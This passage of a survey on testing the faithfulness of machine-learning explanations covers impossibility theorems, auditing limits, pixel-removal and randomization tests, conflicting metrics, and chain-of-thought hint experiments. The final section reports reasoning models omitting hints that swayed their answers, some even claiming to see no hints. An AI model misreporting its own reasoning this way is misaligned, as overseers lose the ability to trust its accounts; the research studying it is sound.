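In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved that eight common methods all work much as LIME does, by fitting a linear model g to the black box f on altered copies of the input x₀. The methods differ only in how they alter the input and in what g has to match, and these differences explain why they disagree.

| Method | Altered copies | What g must match |
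|---|---|---|
| LIME | Random features set to zero, close copies weighted more | Output |
| KernelSHAP (a common way to estimate SHAP) | Random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Output |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Change in output |
| C-LIME | Random noise added | Output |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added | Gradient |
| Plain gradient | Vanishingly small noise added | Gradient |
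| Integrated gradients | Whole input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | Gradient |
| Gradient × input | Whole input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Gradient |

Let G be the family of linear models, g* the member that a method returns, and d(f, G) the smallest worst-case gap from f that any member of G can achieve over all inputs. Han and colleagues prove in their "no free lunch" theorem that however well g* fits f in one neighbourhood, its worst gap in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G). For the proof, they take the input where g* fits worst and use the line from x₀ to that input as the new neighbourhood. The gap at that input is the largest g* has anywhere, and no member of G has a largest gap below d(f, G).

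For instance, let f(x) = x² for x between −1 and 1. The best straight line is the constant ½, which is never off by more than ½. The gradient at 0 gives the constant 0, which is off by at most 0.01 between −0.1 and 0.1 but by 1 at the ends.

The theorem only guarantees a failure somewhere, possibly far from any input the user cares about. Bilodeau and colleagues' result is stronger in this respect because it puts the failure right around the input. Han and colleagues' theorem also doesn't guarantee a failure when f belongs to G, because d(f, G) is then zero. They turned this exception into a test for choosing a method. If the black box is linear, the explanation should recover its weights. On continuous data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, so for a weight of 2 and a value of 3 they report 6. But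 6 is a correct answer if the user is asking how much the feature added compared with a value of zero, so the test assumes which question the user is asking.

The same dependence affects evaluation, as Yeh and colleagues already proved for infidelity. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from national statistics, then changed the features each method ranked as unimportant. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and the two methods that scale the input did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

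### Counting how often an explanation holds

Faithfulness can also be measured without altering any inputs. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, defined two probabilities over the inputs that a model meets in use. Write e(x) for the explanation of x, and let x′ be another input drawn at random:

Consistency at x = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) ]

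Sufficiency at x = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) is also true of x′ ]

In their example, a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" because it "contains a zebra". Consistency is the share of photographs with that same explanation that also get the label "savannah". Sufficiency is the corresponding share among all photographs that contain a zebra, including those with a different explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree". (This is not the sufficiency metric from ERASER.)

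High scores on these measures are easier to get than they might seem. SHAP always has perfect consistency because its values add up to the model's output minus a constant, so inputs with equal values must have equal outputs. This is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, because SHAP values let a reader recover the prediction but not how it would change with the input. If every zebra photograph also shows dry grass, the explanation "contains a zebra" can score 1 on both measures even for a model that uses only the grass.

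To estimate either quantity, an evaluator collects n inputs with their decisions and explanations. For each input, she finds the others that share its explanation (or of which it is true) and computes the share with the same decision. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that the mean squared error of this estimate is at most ε once

n ≥ (number of distinct explanations) × (12/ε) × log(3/ε)

In an experiment where the true value was 1, an accurate estimate took very few inputs for a decision tree with 64 possible explanations. For a tree with 2,048 possible explanations, it took 4,300 inputs to reach even 0.9.

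If every input gets its own explanation, no sample is large enough to estimate an explainer's consistency or sufficiency. Dasgupta and colleagues constructed two explainers that give identical explanations on any finite sample, although one has a true consistency and sufficiency of 1 and the other of 0.5. Real methods have this problem too. An explainer that highlights every word of a film review has a true score of 1 on both measures, but the researchers' estimator gave it 0 because no two reviews were alike. Rounding SHAP's values raised its estimated consistency on census data from 0.02 to 0.95, but the same rounding left it at 0 on a chess dataset.

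An estimate also holds only for the population it came from. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two groups with different shares of high earners, the method with the highest consistency differed between them.

### How much an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) asked whether an explanation does anything to narrow down what the model might do on other inputs, which is a lower standard than faithfulness.

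The user starts with a class F of models she considers possible, such as all decision trees. Once she sees the prediction f(x₀), the models that remain are

F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

Once she also sees the explanation, she can narrow F_predict to a smaller set, F_explain, which contains only the members for which that explanation would be valid. To compare the two sets, Günther and colleagues draw a random sample of inputs and list every combination of outputs that each set allows on it. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, F_explain allows fewer combinations than F_predict.

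If a model is linear, its prediction and gradient at one input x₀ determine the whole function, so the gradient is informative. If the model may also have tiny wiggles, the gradient no longer shows how it behaves on other data. Any model that gives the reported prediction at x₀ can be altered in a tiny region around x₀ to have the reported gradient there, without changing its outputs on a given finite sample. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient still correctly describes the effect of small enough changes to the input, but the region where it does so may contain no other data point.

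| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions whose gradient is bounded and changes at a bounded rate |
| SHAP (averaging over a feature's values in the data) | Trees of any depth, and sums of such trees with one feature each | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor (a box around the input in which a stated share of cases get the same label) | Trees of any depth, if the label varies within the box | Trees up to a fixed depth; any tree, if the whole box gets one label |
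| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees up to a fixed depth; all of these, if no nearer point has a different label |

The entry for sums of trees is surprising because these models seem to be the best case for SHAP, which recovers each feature's separate contribution to them up to a constant. But SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A deep enough tree can fit any sample of other inputs without changing either. Günther and colleagues proved that, for the same classes, any finite number of explanations is still uninformative, provided the anchor boxes do not overlap.

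However, an explanation can count as informative and still reveal very little. A decision tree of depth three has at most eight different outputs. The prediction uses up one and a counterfactual another, which leaves six for all other inputs instead of seven. That counts as informative, but it would hardly help a loan applicant. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but far from sufficient.

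The negative results, by contrast, set a strict standard, since they count only what a user can rule out with certainty. Someone who has good reason to think that models with sharply fluctuating outputs are improbable may still learn something from a gradient. Günther and colleagues accept explanations as a heuristic for debugging, where a wrong lead does little harm. For high-stakes uses, they want whoever supplies an explanation to add a statement about the model, such as a limit on how fast its gradient can change. Their results cover tabular data and do not extend to language models.

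### What an outside auditor can check

So far we have assumed that the explanation is honest. But a company that screens job applications has reason to make its explanations look fair, and applicants see only its decisions and explanations. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked how many cases the applicants, or an auditor acting for them, would need to pool to check whether the explanations match the model.

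They treat an explanation of x as a region Rₓ around it together with a simple classifier gₓ that is supposed to agree with f there. An anchor fits this form directly, and they argue that gradients and LIME fit it implicitly. The local loss is the share of cases in the region on which the two disagree:

L(x) = Pr[ gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ lies in Rₓ ]

The auditor chooses a tolerance γ and tries to estimate how often L(x) reaches it. She receives random cases from the population, each with its decision and explanation, and cannot choose the inputs.

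The number of cases an audit needs depends mostly on the locality λ, the smallest share of the population that any of the regions covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that this number grows roughly as 1/λ. With fewer cases, every auditing procedure has some classifier and explainer for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. This happens because a case tests an explanation only if it falls inside the explanation's region, and until several cases fall inside the same region, the data can look identical for an accurate explainer and a less accurate one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also gave a procedure that succeeds with about 1/λ cases (for fixed tolerances), so auditing is feasible where regions are large, as they can be for anchors on tables with few columns.

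With many features, regions tend to be tiny. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg place the data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with one label on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. If an explanation of a point on the outer sphere consists of a ball and a linear classifier, either it is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or its region covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. In the second case, with d = 20, the region covers less than one case in a billion, so an auditor would on average have to collect over a billion cases to see one inside it.

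The result does not cover SHAP, which specifies no region. Passing the audit would not make an explanation trustworthy, since it could match the model locally and still mislead in some other way. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users cannot audit explanations in high dimensions and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

Access to the model may still not be enough. An auditor of anchors needs to know the average label around each input, and *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition under which a sample is enough to learn it. That condition can fail even when the auditor knows the classifier completely, because the average also depends on how common each kind of case is. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* and found that access to a model's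 internals was decisive for catching a developer who reported the response to a different input, while data and computing power mattered more for estimating how differently a model treats two groups.

Cryptography can prevent some cheating without revealing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a bank commits to one fixed model. With each decision, the bank sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer verify, without seeing the weights, that the bank ran LIME correctly on that model. Producing a proof took up to a minute and a half, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The customer then knows that LIME produced the explanation, but the explanation may still be a poor guide to the model.

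### What the theorems exclude and what they leave possible

Most of these proofs rely on the fact that, in a rich class of models, one can change a model somewhere without changing the explanation or the data that anyone has seen. As a result, no attribution method can be used to answer every question about every model, and no general test of explanations can work from only a modest sample of decisions. A better algorithm for computing SHAP values would not help, because the proofs already assume exact values.

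Restricting the model can make a guarantee possible. At least some of the theorems do not apply to linear models, shallow trees, or functions with known limits on their slope and curvature. A user benefits only if she knows about the restriction, and an ordinary neural network has no such restriction. Some explanations also provide a guarantee for any model. If a counterfactual is the nearest input with a different label, every closer input has the original label. But common software finds counterfactuals by heuristic search, so a nearer one may exist.

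Bilodeau and colleagues propose instead choosing a specific question and running the model on the inputs relevant to that question. A developer can do this at will, but the auditor whom Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe cannot, so what people can verify depends partly on their access to the model.

All of this concerns a single fixed model, but companies retrain their models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stay the same under retraining and order every pair. If one model relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on the ratio of debt to income, a faithful ranking has to change between them. Averaging over many retrained models gives a stable result, but the two features are then tied. The tie may be a sound summary of the lender's training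 procedure, but it doesn't show a rejected applicant which feature mattered more in the model that scored her.

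## Computer experiments: measures tested against each other and against known answers

Many faithfulness metrics, including comprehensiveness, delete the features an explanation identifies as important and measure how far the model's score falls. With a real neural network, unlike the loan model, the score may fall because the altered input is strange rather than because the deleted features mattered. A photograph with half its pixels painted grey, for example, is unlike anything in the network's training data.

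Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly classified 76.68% of the test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each picture's pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way got 63.53% right, so the damaged pictures still held most of the information.

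They found the same thing on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried any information about the answer. They removed the features in the worst possible order, with the 4 informative ones last. Without retraining, a linear model still lost accuracy quickly, which made a completely wrong ranking look good. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

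Most of the experiments below date from 2018 to 2023 and used models that are small by today's standards. Later work has revised several of their conclusions.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned this observation into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each explanation method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test picture by attribution and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They then trained five networks from scratch on the damaged pictures and averaged their accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy meant the method had better located the informative pixels. Their controls were a random ranking and an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes of brightness without relying on any model.

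The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network) all did worse than the random ranking. This held on three picture collections and at every level of removal. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute attributions for 15 noisy copies of a picture, then SmoothGrad-squared averages the squares of the attributions and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions without squaring them, did worse than random.

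One weakness of ROAR is that it measures the accuracy of new networks rather than that of the one being explained. Suppose two parts of a picture carry the same information and the original network used only one of them. An explanation that highlights that part is right, but removing the part doesn't lower a new network's accuracy, because the new network can learn to use the other one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested removing features in stages and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the redundant ones are gone.

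Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a second weakness. If a model has to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, for example, a good explanation marks the object, and removing the marked pixels leaves a hole in its place. A new network trained on these pictures can learn the answer from the hole's position. Its accuracy then stays high, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

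To see how much this matters, they trained a network on the holes alone, with no picture content. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy for one explanation method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

To make the holes hard to see, they filled each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour, 1/12 for each diagonal one) and added a little noise. They then ranked eight explanation methods twice, first by removing the most important pixels first and then by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed fill colour and 0.61 with the new filling.

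With the new filling, retraining also made much less difference to the rankings. When the most important pixels were removed first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, and their test, ROAD, took 33 seconds to evaluate a method that took more than an hour with ROAR.

So at least some of the disagreement between these tests was measurement error that a better testing procedure removed. A correlation of 0.61 still leaves plenty of disagreement, but Rong and colleagues didn't think perfect agreement was desirable, since a method might be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

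Song, Cha and Seo showed in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop) that both tests can still give better scores to worse explanations. They blurred finished attribution maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

The shape of the removed area seems to be responsible. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph at random and retrained the networks. The networks got 71% right when the missing pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Neither pattern depended on the model. Blurring a map gathers its highest values into patches, which makes the removed area more like the rectangle. The shape of the removed area may also explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad, since Hooker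 and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

An example from Song and colleagues shows that the problem isn't limited to images. Each input is a pair of coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and the correct label is the first flip. A model relies on the first flip in a random half of cases and on the second in the other half. A perfect explanation names the flip that the model relied on. If we set the named flip to 0 in each input and train a new model, it can still reach 75% accuracy. If we instead use a fixed rule that always names the first flip, the new model can only guess, and gets 50%. The fixed rule gets the better ROAR score, although it carries no information about what the original model did.

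### Randomizing the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, avoided unfamiliar inputs by changing the model instead of the pictures. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it learned.

They ran two checks. In the first, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones in stages, from the output towards the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training data and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

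The plain gradient passed both checks, as did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. A developer debugging a model with it would see much the same picture whether or not the model had learned anything.

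For integrated gradients, the result depended on how one compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the sizes of the attributions stayed correlated with the originals. But their signs changed, and the correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues traced the visible outline to the formula, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so the picture remains visible whatever the gradient is.

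Later experiments suggest that many researchers were too hasty when they treated these checks as a reason to discard the methods that failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each picture contained two objects and only one of them determined the label. It highlighted the right object, and its maps for a trained network differed visibly from those for a random one.

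Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared the randomization check with a removal test that covers parts of the picture with a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation does badly on the randomization check, but it clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients on the removal test.

The first of their two reasons for the conflict is that noise scores well on the randomization check. A common way to compare two maps uses their covariance, so two maps of unrelated noise come out about as different as maps can be. The gradients of deep networks are noisy, and this alone can give them a good score.

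The other reason is that randomizing a network from the top may leave much of it intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layers can respond to it, random or not, and a faithful map will leave the lake blank in both cases. In networks with skip connections, which pass signals around a layer unchanged, even the output can stay much the same. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of one such network, ResNet-34, and found that its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained correlated with the original ones. When the output barely changes, a faithful explanation of it should barely change either.

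Binder and colleagues didn't dispute that a good explanation has to depend on the model's weights. A map that stays the same while the model's behaviour changes completely is still suspect. But they objected to ranking methods by how much their maps change, because beyond some point more change only means more noise.

### Metrics compared with one another

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed automatic tests for explanations in *Unifying VXAI*. They found 362 relevant publications and sorted the metrics into 41 groups by how they work. Earlier reviews had reported between 10 and 90 metrics. The metrics cover seven qualities, including faithfulness, brevity, stability and the amount of computing required. They found no standard procedure and no consensus on which metrics to use. With so much choice, someone who proposes a new explanation method can easily pick a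 metric on which it does well.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested the metrics themselves. Without ground truth, they couldn't test whether a metric measures faithfulness, so they tested whether it gives consistent results, since an inconsistent metric can't measure anything well. They used statistics from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners give a person similar marks.

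They trained a network on CIFAR-10 (86% accuracy) and made maps of its 10,000 test pictures with four saliency methods and an edge detector. Each picture then played the part of an examiner who ranks the methods. To measure how well the pictures agreed, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means every picture gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than random ones would. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The table gives the highest α that each metric reached in any setting.

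| Metric | With edge detector | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a pixel's attribution and the effect of changing it | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Fall in score, most important pixels removed first | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Fall in score, least important pixels removed first | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The best value, 0.48, is partly due to the edge detector, which fairly regularly ranked low on that metric. Averages over all 10,000 pictures were very precise, but Tomsett and colleagues found them little help in predicting which method would do best on the next picture. This matters to anyone who receives an explanation of a single decision.

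Changing the order in which pixels were removed also reversed the ranking. SHAP and gradient × input did best when the most important pixels were removed first. When the least important were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient × input came last. Tomsett and colleagues suggested that the second test favours maps that leave large areas of flat colour unmarked, because replacing such areas with the average colour removes hardly any information. They warned that their results came from a single network and show that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

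For tables of data, *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that the metrics disagree and that users can't tell from them which explanation is the most faithful. *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods* (Naretto, Bodria and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for LIME and SHAP that show such a conflict. Its "fidelity" is the share of the black box's decisions that a simple model based on the explanation reproduces. Its "faithfulness" is the correlation between the attributions and the effect of removing each feature. Higher is better for both. These are the results for three models trained on Adult, a dataset of US census records.

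| Model | Fidelity: LIME | Fidelity: SHAP | Faithfulness: LIME | Faithfulness: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| XGBoost | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| CatBoost | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.44 |

LIME wins every comparison on fidelity but loses every one on faithfulness. The fidelity comparison is a little unfair to SHAP, though, because the researchers scored LIME's linear model on the same altered copies it was fitted to, whereas for SHAP they had to build a model from its attributions.

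Chan, Kong and Liang also found that widely used metrics favour different explanations (*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*). Such conflicts are to be expected if, as Shanklin and colleagues argue, the metrics define different quantities.

Measures also disagree in newer tests of language models. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026), two metrics gave opposite verdicts on 48% of the explanations for one set of questions, averaged over four models. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two classifiers that judged whether a model's written reasoning was faithful in 10,276 cases. One classifier judged the reasoning faithful in about 83% of cases and the other in about 70%. They agreed on 73%, but two classifiers that each judge most cases faithful will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects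 for this, was only 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) explains why comparisons of this kind can't identify the right metric. Nobody can check an explanation against a known answer, so nobody can check a score computed from it either. In the paper's example, which used a network that recognises handwritten digits, the plain gradient ranked first of three explanation methods on one faithfulness metric and last on another.

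They proposed testing metrics for two failures that can be detected without ground truth. A small change to the input or the weights that doesn't change the prediction should barely affect the metric's results. A disruptive change, such as randomizing the weights, should clearly affect the results. A metric that always returned 0.7 would pass the first test and fail the second.

These tests can show that a metric is bad, but a metric that passes them may still measure the wrong thing. A bathroom scale, for example, gives steady readings and responds when a heavier person steps on it, but it doesn't measure height. Hedström and colleagues accept this limit and claim only to measure reliability.

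### When two methods give different reasons

People who use explanations face this problem directly when two methods give different reasons for the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues warned in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that someone who relies on the wrong explanation may deploy a racially biased model or recommend the wrong treatment to a patient.

How much two explanations disagree depends on the measure of agreement. Rawal and colleagues list six measures, including the share of top features that two explanations have in common and the correlation between their rankings. For the rejected loan applicant discussed earlier, the Shapley values were 2 for short history, 2 for utilization, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries, while the effects of resetting each factor alone were 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. The top two factors in one list are the bottom two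 in the other, and the rankings have a correlation of −0.78. Yet every number has the same sign in both lists, and neither list contains an arithmetic error.

Krishna and colleagues measured how consistent popular explanation methods are with each other on real models and surveyed people who use the methods. They found that the methods often disagree and concluded that users have no official or consistent way to choose between them. Faithfulness metrics could help users choose, but these often disagree too.

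### Models and data with known answers

The obvious way out is to build a model whose reasons one knows. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, did this with models that are sums of separate parts:

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x)

Each part uses only some of the features, and a computer can read off exactly how much it adds to the output. Carmichael and Scheirer generated thousands of such models from random formulas, for example

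x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁

They also trained some models on real data, including neural networks with the same additive structure. They then used LIME, SHAP and three other methods to explain the outputs and compared the attributions with the true contributions.

SHAP did best overall, but every method began to fail as the number of features grew and as more of them interacted. Some explanations added up to the right output while assigning the wrong amounts to individual features, so matching the prediction closely did not prove that an explanation was correct.

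When features interact, there may be no correct attribution for each one, even if the model is fully known. In the loan model, short history and high utilization add 4 when they occur together, but neither adds anything alone. For such cases, Carmichael and Scheirer group features that share a part of the model and compare only the group's total. SHAP's 2 and 2 would therefore count as correct, as would 4 and 0, or 1 and 3. The two researchers also report a number for how finely the groups match the parts of the model. It is 1 when every part has its own attribution, and by their formula it would be 0.83 here.

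This is one reason success on built models may not carry over to ordinary ones. In most deep networks all the features can interact, so there would be a single group, and any attributions with the right total would pass. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that the comparison would then mean very little. We can know the answer only for models with few interactions, and the explanation methods also did best on those models.

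Tomsett and colleagues had a similar experience when they tried to create correct saliency maps before their main experiment. They used simple rules to generate pictures of the kind psychologists use to test visual reasoning. This worked only with very simple models, and the results did not predict what happened with larger models and real photographs.

Artificial data causes a different difficulty, because researchers can know how the data was made without knowing what a model learned from it. If a researcher puts the class information into one corner of each picture, a network trained on those pictures might still rely on something else, such as an accidental difference in brightness. An explanation that pointed to the brightness would then be correct about the network but get a bad score. Hedström and colleagues make this point about both artificial datasets and those labelled by experts,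 and hold that only perfect knowledge of the model gives true ground truth.

(Researchers can also plant a fault in the training data of an ordinary network to see whether explanations reveal it, which gives them one known reason but not all of them.)

A linear model's weights are all visible, but they are of limited use as an answer key for testing explanations. Rawal and colleagues (2025) criticise the common practice of treating the weights as the correct explanation of every prediction. The weights are the same for every person, although a local explanation is supposed to show what mattered for one particular person. The usual measures of agreement are also very coarse. With two features and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, any explanation that makes both values positive and the first one larger gets full marks. It would also get full marks if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, so that the second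 feature hardly counted, or 0.99 and 0.98, so that the two were almost equal.

Rawal and colleagues also criticise metrics that change the input and measure how the output changes, because these may favour explanation methods that make similar changes. They propose that a metric should depend on the individual case and on the model, and should ignore how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

Their own metric, AXE, measures how well the model's output can be predicted from only the features that an explanation ranks highest, using real cases from the dataset. It needs neither a known answer nor damaged inputs. They also used it to detect misleading explanations, which matters because the owner of a discriminatory model can make its explanations look innocuous.

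AXE has its own weakness when two features nearly always go together. If the model uses only one of them, the other will predict the model's output almost as well, so an explanation that names the wrong feature will get almost the same score as one that names the right feature. Telling the two apart would require unusual inputs in which the features don't go together, and AXE leaves those inputs out.

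## Experiments on language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its answer afterwards, or it can write out step-by-step reasoning before answering, called a chain of thought. Both are easy to read, but as with the explanations discussed so far, there is no ground truth to check them against. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, a chain of thought can influence the answer, because the model processes its own text as it continues. But it may not influence the answer, and it may omit other things that did.

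Most tests of such explanations change something, run the model again, and compare what happened to the answer with what the model wrote.

### Inserting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test in 2023. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, illustrate it with a simplified example. A model is asked whether 3! (1 × 2 × 3) equals 3 or 6, and it reasons correctly that the answer is 6. The researcher then asks again, this time suggesting that the answer is 3. If the model now writes "3! = 3", answers 3 and never mentions the suggestion, its reasoning counts as unfaithful.

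The test gets around the missing ground truth for one cause. The researcher added the hint and saw the answer move, so she knows something that influenced the answer without having to look inside the model. The usual score is

acknowledgement rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all answers that switched to the hinted one)

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hints 39% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions cases from earlier research in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in the question, although the hints demonstrably affected their answers. According to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), reasoning models are significantly better than other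 models at mentioning such hints, even after a correction for false positives. The paper suggests, as a hypothesis, that training with rule-based rewards may be responsible.

A low rate of mentioning the hint shows that the reasoning often leaves out something that mattered, but a high rate shows less, because reasoning that mentions the hint may still misdescribe everything else the model did. Parcalabescu and Frank also doubt that a model always recognises the hint as a hint, and it could hardly report an influence it doesn't recognise.

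Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider option B first and then choose B because of an argument it generates. If the model writes down that argument, the text gives the reason for the choice but omits how the model came to the argument. Whether the omission counts as unfaithful depends on whether the reader takes the text to be a complete list of influences.

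### How the rate depends on the grader

These experiments also require deciding whether a piece of reasoning acknowledges the hint. The two automatic graders compared in the previous section often disagreed about this, and *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* traces the disagreement to what each counts as an acknowledgement.

Twelve models with public weights answered 498 multiple-choice questions with five kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. The simplest grader searched the models' reasoning for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". A second used the same patterns and passed whatever they missed to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote. The third was a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The table shows the acknowledgement rates for five of the models.

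| Model | Text patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |

When the panel grades the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B ranks first and OLMo-3.1-32B ninth. When Claude Sonnet 4 is the grader, Qwen falls to seventh and OLMo rises to third. All the graders read the same text, so the models' behaviour cannot explain the difference in rankings.

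The kind of hint matters even more. When the hint was someone's opinion, the panel found an acknowledgement in 97% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 54%. Their agreement was barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.06). For hints about the grading of the answers, the two rates were within three percentage points.

In a typical disputed case, the model notes that a professor suggested B, then writes that its own analysis of the chemistry also led it to B. The text patterns count this as an acknowledgement because it mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the model presents its answer as the result of independent analysis. The paper describes both readings as defensible and says they measure two different things, mention and dependence.

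Which grader a user needs depends on what she wants to do. An auditor looking for signs of outside influence gets a useful lead from any mention of the professor. Someone who wants to know why the model chose B is misled by the same explanation, because the model had chosen another answer before the prompt mentioned the professor. The strict grader is therefore closer to faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg defined it. Neither grader can show whether the model carried out an analysis, and the study had no human judgements to compare them with.

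The design of the hints can also matter. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the Anthropic study but 74.8% here, although both used a version of Claude Sonnet as the grader. *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion paper on the same models, gives three likely reasons: its hints were more explicit, the provider may have since updated the model, and its grading used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Differences between published rates therefore partly reflect differences in hints and grading.

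### Altering the written reasoning

Besides using hints to find what the reasoning leaves out, researchers can test whether the stated reasoning had any effect on the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter language model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each.

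In their first experiment, they cut each chain of thought after every sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three didn't change the answer, and the model may have settled on it before writing them.

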